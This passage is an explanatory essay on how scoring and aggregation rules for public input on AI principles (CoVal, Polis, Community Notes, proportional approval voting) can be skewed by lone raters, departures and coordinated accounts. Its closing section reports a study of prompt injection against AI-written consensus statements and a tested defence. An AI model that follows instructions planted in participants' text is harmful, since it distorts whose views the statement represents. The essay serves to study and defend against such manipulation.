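mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The total is then divided by the highest score a response could achieve on that prompt. Hitzig and colleagues chose the fourth root to give more weight to criteria that more people rated, with diminishing returns. A criterion with 16 raters gets only twice the weight of a criterion with one.

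This matters because when a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it. One author who gives their own criterion a 10 therefore adds more points (10 × 1 = 10) than 16 people who give a ready-made criterion a moderate average of 4 (4 × 2 = 8).

The average prompt had about 15 criteria, six of them ready-made. If the six each averaged 4 among 16 raters, and the people who wrote the other nine were their only raters and gave them all 10s, those nine would supply 90 of the 114 total points.

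Departures can also raise a score. Suppose 12 people rate a ready-made criterion +6 and four rate it −2. Its average is 4 and it contributes 8. If the four opponents leave, the average rises to 6 and the contribution to 11.2, even though the criterion now has fewer ratings.

OpenAI's follow-up study suggests that, despite single-rater criteria, the scores still predicted preferences better than chance overall. Participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A condensed version of the dataset, which merges and prunes the criteria, did about as well. But an average over 140 prompts could hide a few on which one person's criterion decided the ranking. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as an experimental diagnostic tool and warn that using its scores as a training target could encourage gaming.

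The condensed version, CoVal-core, has the opposite problem, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. To produce it, OpenAI used language models and human reviewers to rewrite every criterion in positive form, merge repetitive ones, and keep up to four for each prompt that had high average ratings and did not conflict. About 95% of prompts ended up with four.

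Their examples show how a minority's wishes disappear when the list of criteria is condensed. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal. The full list includes a criterion against moral or religious commentary and another for including relevant Islamic context, but the condensed list has neither. On universal basic income, the criterion for a clear, one-sided answer had a negative average, and the condensed list has a criterion for thorough pros and cons instead.

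A criterion that sharply divides people is especially likely to be dropped, because strong ratings for and against it cancel out in the average. But a criterion rated only by its author can average 10, so choosing by average may still favour it unless the score adjustments during merging correct for this.

### Capping each person's influence

Someone who writes a criterion has so much power over its score because nobody else's rating dilutes theirs. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies votes with many items and few ratings per item. It requires that removing any one voter change no item's score by more than a fixed amount, L. A group of F attackers can then move a score by at most F × L.

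Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement, because both simply return the rating if only one person has given one. Allouah and colleagues replace them with a capped median, the score z that minimises

z² / (2L) + the sum of the distances between z and each rating

The second part alone would give the ordinary median. The first part pulls the score towards zero, and each rater can move it away from zero by at most L. If L is 0.5, a single rating of 10 produces a score of 0.5, and a score of 10 requires 20 people to all answer 10.

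| Rule | One author rates 10 | 12 people rate +6 and four rate −2 | The four opponents leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Median | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| CoVal | 10 | 8 | 11.2 |
| Capped median, L = 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |

CoVal's figures can exceed 10 because they include the number of raters. The cap almost eliminates the author's advantage, but the four departures still raise the score by two points, the maximum the rule allows (4 × 0.5).

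This protection also reduces the influence of sincere minorities. If five people with a disability are the only ones to rate a criterion about accessibility, and all give it a 10, it scores 2.5. Five coordinated fake participants would produce the same score, because the rule doesn't separate sincere ratings from fake ones.

The cap also makes turnout matter more. If 16 people rate a criterion +4, it scores 4. If 12 of them leave, the mean and the median stay at 4, but the capped score falls to 2. Harassment could therefore weaken a popular criterion even if it drives out supporters and opponents equally.

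Allouah and colleagues use the capped median in a larger method that first puts people's ratings on a common scale, because one person's 8 may mean the same as another's 5. They prove that the method recovers a view everyone shares if enough people rate each item and their ratings overlap enough to compare. The number of raters that is enough to guarantee this grows in proportion to 1/L, so halving each person's influence doubles that number. They also conjecture that no rule that caps influence in this way can always recover a view shared only by a majority.

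In simulations of 150 voters and 300 items, a cap of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when all voters were honest and helped when some were malicious. But when voters rated very few items, the method did worse than a simpler median because too few pairs of voters had rated the same items.

### Opinion groups and vetoes in Polis

Anthropic and CIP needed a list of principles rather than a score for each response, and they ranked statements by how well each did across opinion groups. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software finds these groups:

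1. It records each vote as +1 for agree, −1 for disagree or 0 for pass.
2. It removes people who voted on fewer than seven statements and fills in every other missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
3. It places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together.
4. It divides the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates people most clearly.

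For each group, the software then estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement. The formula in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the documentation from the non-profit behind Polis, is

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted. Multiplying the estimates for all the groups gives the statement's score.

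Suppose 80 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B support a statement. Half of all the voters are in favour, but the score is only 81/102 × 21/102, or 0.16, so group B effectively has a veto.

Suppose threats drive out 90 members of group B, leaving ten people, two of whom support the statement. If Polis still treats them as a separate group, the score is 81/102 × 3/12, or 0.20, so ten people have almost as strong a veto as 100 did. But if the software merges them into group A, 82 of the combined 110 people support the statement, and the estimate for that group is 83/112, or 0.74.

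That would be the statement's score if there were only one group. Polis always forms at least two groups, so it would divide the 110 people some other way. If each half had 41 supporters among 55 people, the score would be (42/57)², or 0.54. That is more than three times the original score, and group B would have lost its veto even though nobody had changed their mind.

The way Polis handles missing votes makes such a merger more likely. When a dissenter quits early, the software gives them the average opinion on every statement they haven't reached. To compensate, it then moves people with few votes further from the centre of the map, but this can only magnify the differences those votes revealed. Someone who quits before the seventh vote has no effect on the groups.

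Opponents can block a statement more effectively by passing than by leaving. The formula divides agreements by all votes, including passes, so an opponent who is afraid to disagree lowers the statement's score just as much by passing. A supporter who passes out of fear also lowers it.

Huang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's exercise, Polis sorted participants into two groups, and the lowest-scoring statements to make the list scored about 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. A statement with unanimous support in one group still needed about 72% in the other, so a little over a quarter of either group could keep a statement out.

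Many statements scored close to the cut-off. The median score was 0.70, and the 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each. If the two groups cast similar numbers of votes, a typical statement at the median would have reached the cut-off with two or three people agreeing instead of disagreeing. Some of these near misses probably repeated ideas already on the list, so including them would have changed little. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes, so it is possible to calculate how many votes kept each principle in or out. Sponsors could publish that number beside every principle.

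### Gaming the groups

Attackers can use the veto too. Suppose 20 coordinated accounts form their own group and all vote against a statement. Their group's estimate is 1/22, so the statement can't score above 0.05, however popular it is with everyone else. The accounts would also have to vote for rival statements to push it off a ranked list, because opposing everything would lower all the scores alike. Polis would give the accounts their own group only if their votes set them clearly apart, and 20 accounts voting in unison are fairly easy to notice.

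One person's extreme answer can also change the groups found by a method like the one in Polis. In an example from Behrens and colleagues, 27 people each name their ideal room temperature, and such a method summarises the answers as three typical views of 15, 25 and 35 degrees. When one person who wants 32 degrees claims to want 55, the typical views become 17.9, 32.75 and 55, so the middle view is now close to what that person really wants. Polis should be less vulnerable because nobody can answer more strongly than "disagree".

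The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* acknowledges several ways to game the system and says many would be trivial to detect in the data. It gives few details, to avoid helping attackers, but offers to discuss defences with worried large organisations. It also argues that "extremism isn't gaming the system" and that a large turnout from one camp is valuable.

The scoring formula partly supports that last point. If group B doubled from 100 to 200 people with the same 20% support, the statement's score would hardly change, so a camp can't win just by bringing more people. But a large turnout can change how the software groups people, and according to the documentation, scores can vary significantly with the grouping. Secrecy about defences is reasonable in the short term, but outsiders must take them on trust unless the sponsor publishes the votes.

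Researchers have tested manipulation more thoroughly on Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add corrections to posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters suppressed every note they targeted, without affecting other notes, once they made up about 20% of all raters. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes how a coordinated group can fake agreement between opposing camps. X added protections in response to this work.

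Community Notes uses different mathematics from Polis, so the 20% figure doesn't carry over. More generally, nobody has formally described what rules of this type guarantee, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). Organisers have to find the weaknesses by testing.

### Fair lists when most votes are missing

The simplest way to choose principles is to count approvals, but this can exclude the choices of almost half the participants. Suppose 51 of 100 people approve one set of ten statements and the other 49 approve a completely different set of ten. A list of the ten most popular statements contains only the first set. If three of the 51 people leave, the list contains only the second set.

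*Proportional approval voting* avoids this. Each person's first approved statement on a list counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and the list with the highest total wins. In the example, each camp gets five statements, both before and after the three people leave. If 19 of the 49 leave instead, the split becomes six to four, so their departure changes one statement rather than the entire list.

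*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) examines how to keep such a list fair when people vote on only a fraction of the statements. In a Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, participants voted on an average of about 11 of 197 comments. The basic standard is *justified representation*. If n people choose k statements, any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement must include someone who approves a statement on the list. With 1,000 people and ten statements, such a group needs at least 100 people. A stricter version entitles larger groups that agree on more statements to more of the list.

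Approval rates alone can't show whether a list meets this standard. Suppose half of the voters approve only statement 1, while the other half approve statements 2 and 3. All three have 50% approval, but a fair list of two must include statement 1. Organisers can discover this only by asking some people about more than one of the three. With hundreds of statements, they can't test every combination. Halpern and colleagues prove that if organisers decide in advance which statements each person will see, the number of voters they need can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the statements would then multiply the voters needed by about 2,000.

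Their solution uses earlier votes to decide which statements to show next. They tested it on 13 Polis datasets with lists of five, seven and ten statements, assuming that each person voted on 20. The best version passed a strict test of fair representation in 83% of cases, while counting approvals passed in 62%, even with every vote available. A list can be fair without passing this test, so these figures probably understate how often the lists were fair. The researchers had to estimate the votes missing from the real data, and they removed every statement that more than 60% of people approved, to make the test harder. The two methods might differ less on a list like Anthropic's, which favours broadly popular statements.

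An attacker could exploit weaknesses in the method. Early voters influence what later voters see, so a coordinated group could try to vote early. Statements submitted late may get too few votes for the guarantee to apply, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline.

More importantly, the proof assumes that voters are a random draw from the population. If threats drive out one camp, the list will fairly represent only those who remain. Suppose a minority of 120 people among 1,000 participants is guaranteed representation on a list of ten. If 30 of them leave, the remaining 90 fall below the new threshold of 97 and lose that guarantee.

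*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) studies a different goal, choosing a list of statements so that as many people as possible approve of at least one. It covers incomplete ballots and inaccurate ones, which could include votes that people cast out of fear.

Proportional rules protect minorities differently from Polis, by letting a united group of 100 among 1,000 people put a statement on the list but not veto one. A bloc of 100 fake accounts could do the same. These rules suit a summary of what the public thinks, but using them for a constitution could mean training a model on a principle that one person in ten supports and everyone else rejects.

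### Consensus statements written by AI

If an AI model writes the group's statement, no formula limits how much one participant's text can affect the statement. A participant can try *prompt injection*, which means submitting text designed to make the model follow their instructions instead of the organiser's. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack.

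The researchers used 62 questions about British policy from an earlier experiment with Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Each question came with three to six written opinions. They replaced one opinion with an injected text and asked three small AI models to write consensus statements from the original and altered sets. They then checked whether the statement's position on the policy (for, against or undecided) stayed the same.

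All three models were vulnerable to the injected texts, especially when opinions for and against were evenly balanced. The texts were least effective when they pushed in the direction the group already favoured. Texts that gave the model orders or presented agreement as impossible tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, although the estimates were imprecise.

Part of the effect may come from the changed balance of opinions rather than from manipulation of the model. If four opinions are split two against two, replacing one leaves the remaining sincere opinions split two to one, so even a faithful summary might change direction. Comparing this result with one where an ordinary opposing opinion replaced the original would show how much the injected instructions added. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the strongest current models would respond.

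The researchers tested a defence with three layers. First, a filter deleted suspected attacks, catching 99.31% of the injected texts and flagging no real opinions. Software then reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a short list of reasons. Finally, the researchers trained the model to make its statement match the overall balance of positions.

With all three layers, injected texts that argued against a group's position never reversed the direction of its statement. Most of the improvement came from the extra training. The filter and the short lists alone gave inconsistent results, and sometimes did worse than no defence when a group was almost evenly split. Even with all three layers, the model often turned a balanced set of opinions into a clear position for or against.

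The defence also changed some statements when nobody was attacking. For most levels of support, this happened in fewer than 20% of cases, but among groups that leaned moderately against a policy, the rate peaked at roughly 55% to 80%. Reducing opinions to short lists can also remove nuance, especially from views that don't fit a simple yes or no. The filter scored near-perfectly on the kinds of text in the test, but a determined attacker would adapt.

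Gudiño and colleagues suggest letting participants choose among several summaries, so that they can reject one that misrepresents them. Organisers could also have people record their position as for, against or undecided, and publish the count beside the AI's statement. Readers would then see when a confident statement came from an evenly divided group. The count would still omit anyone frightened away before recording a position.
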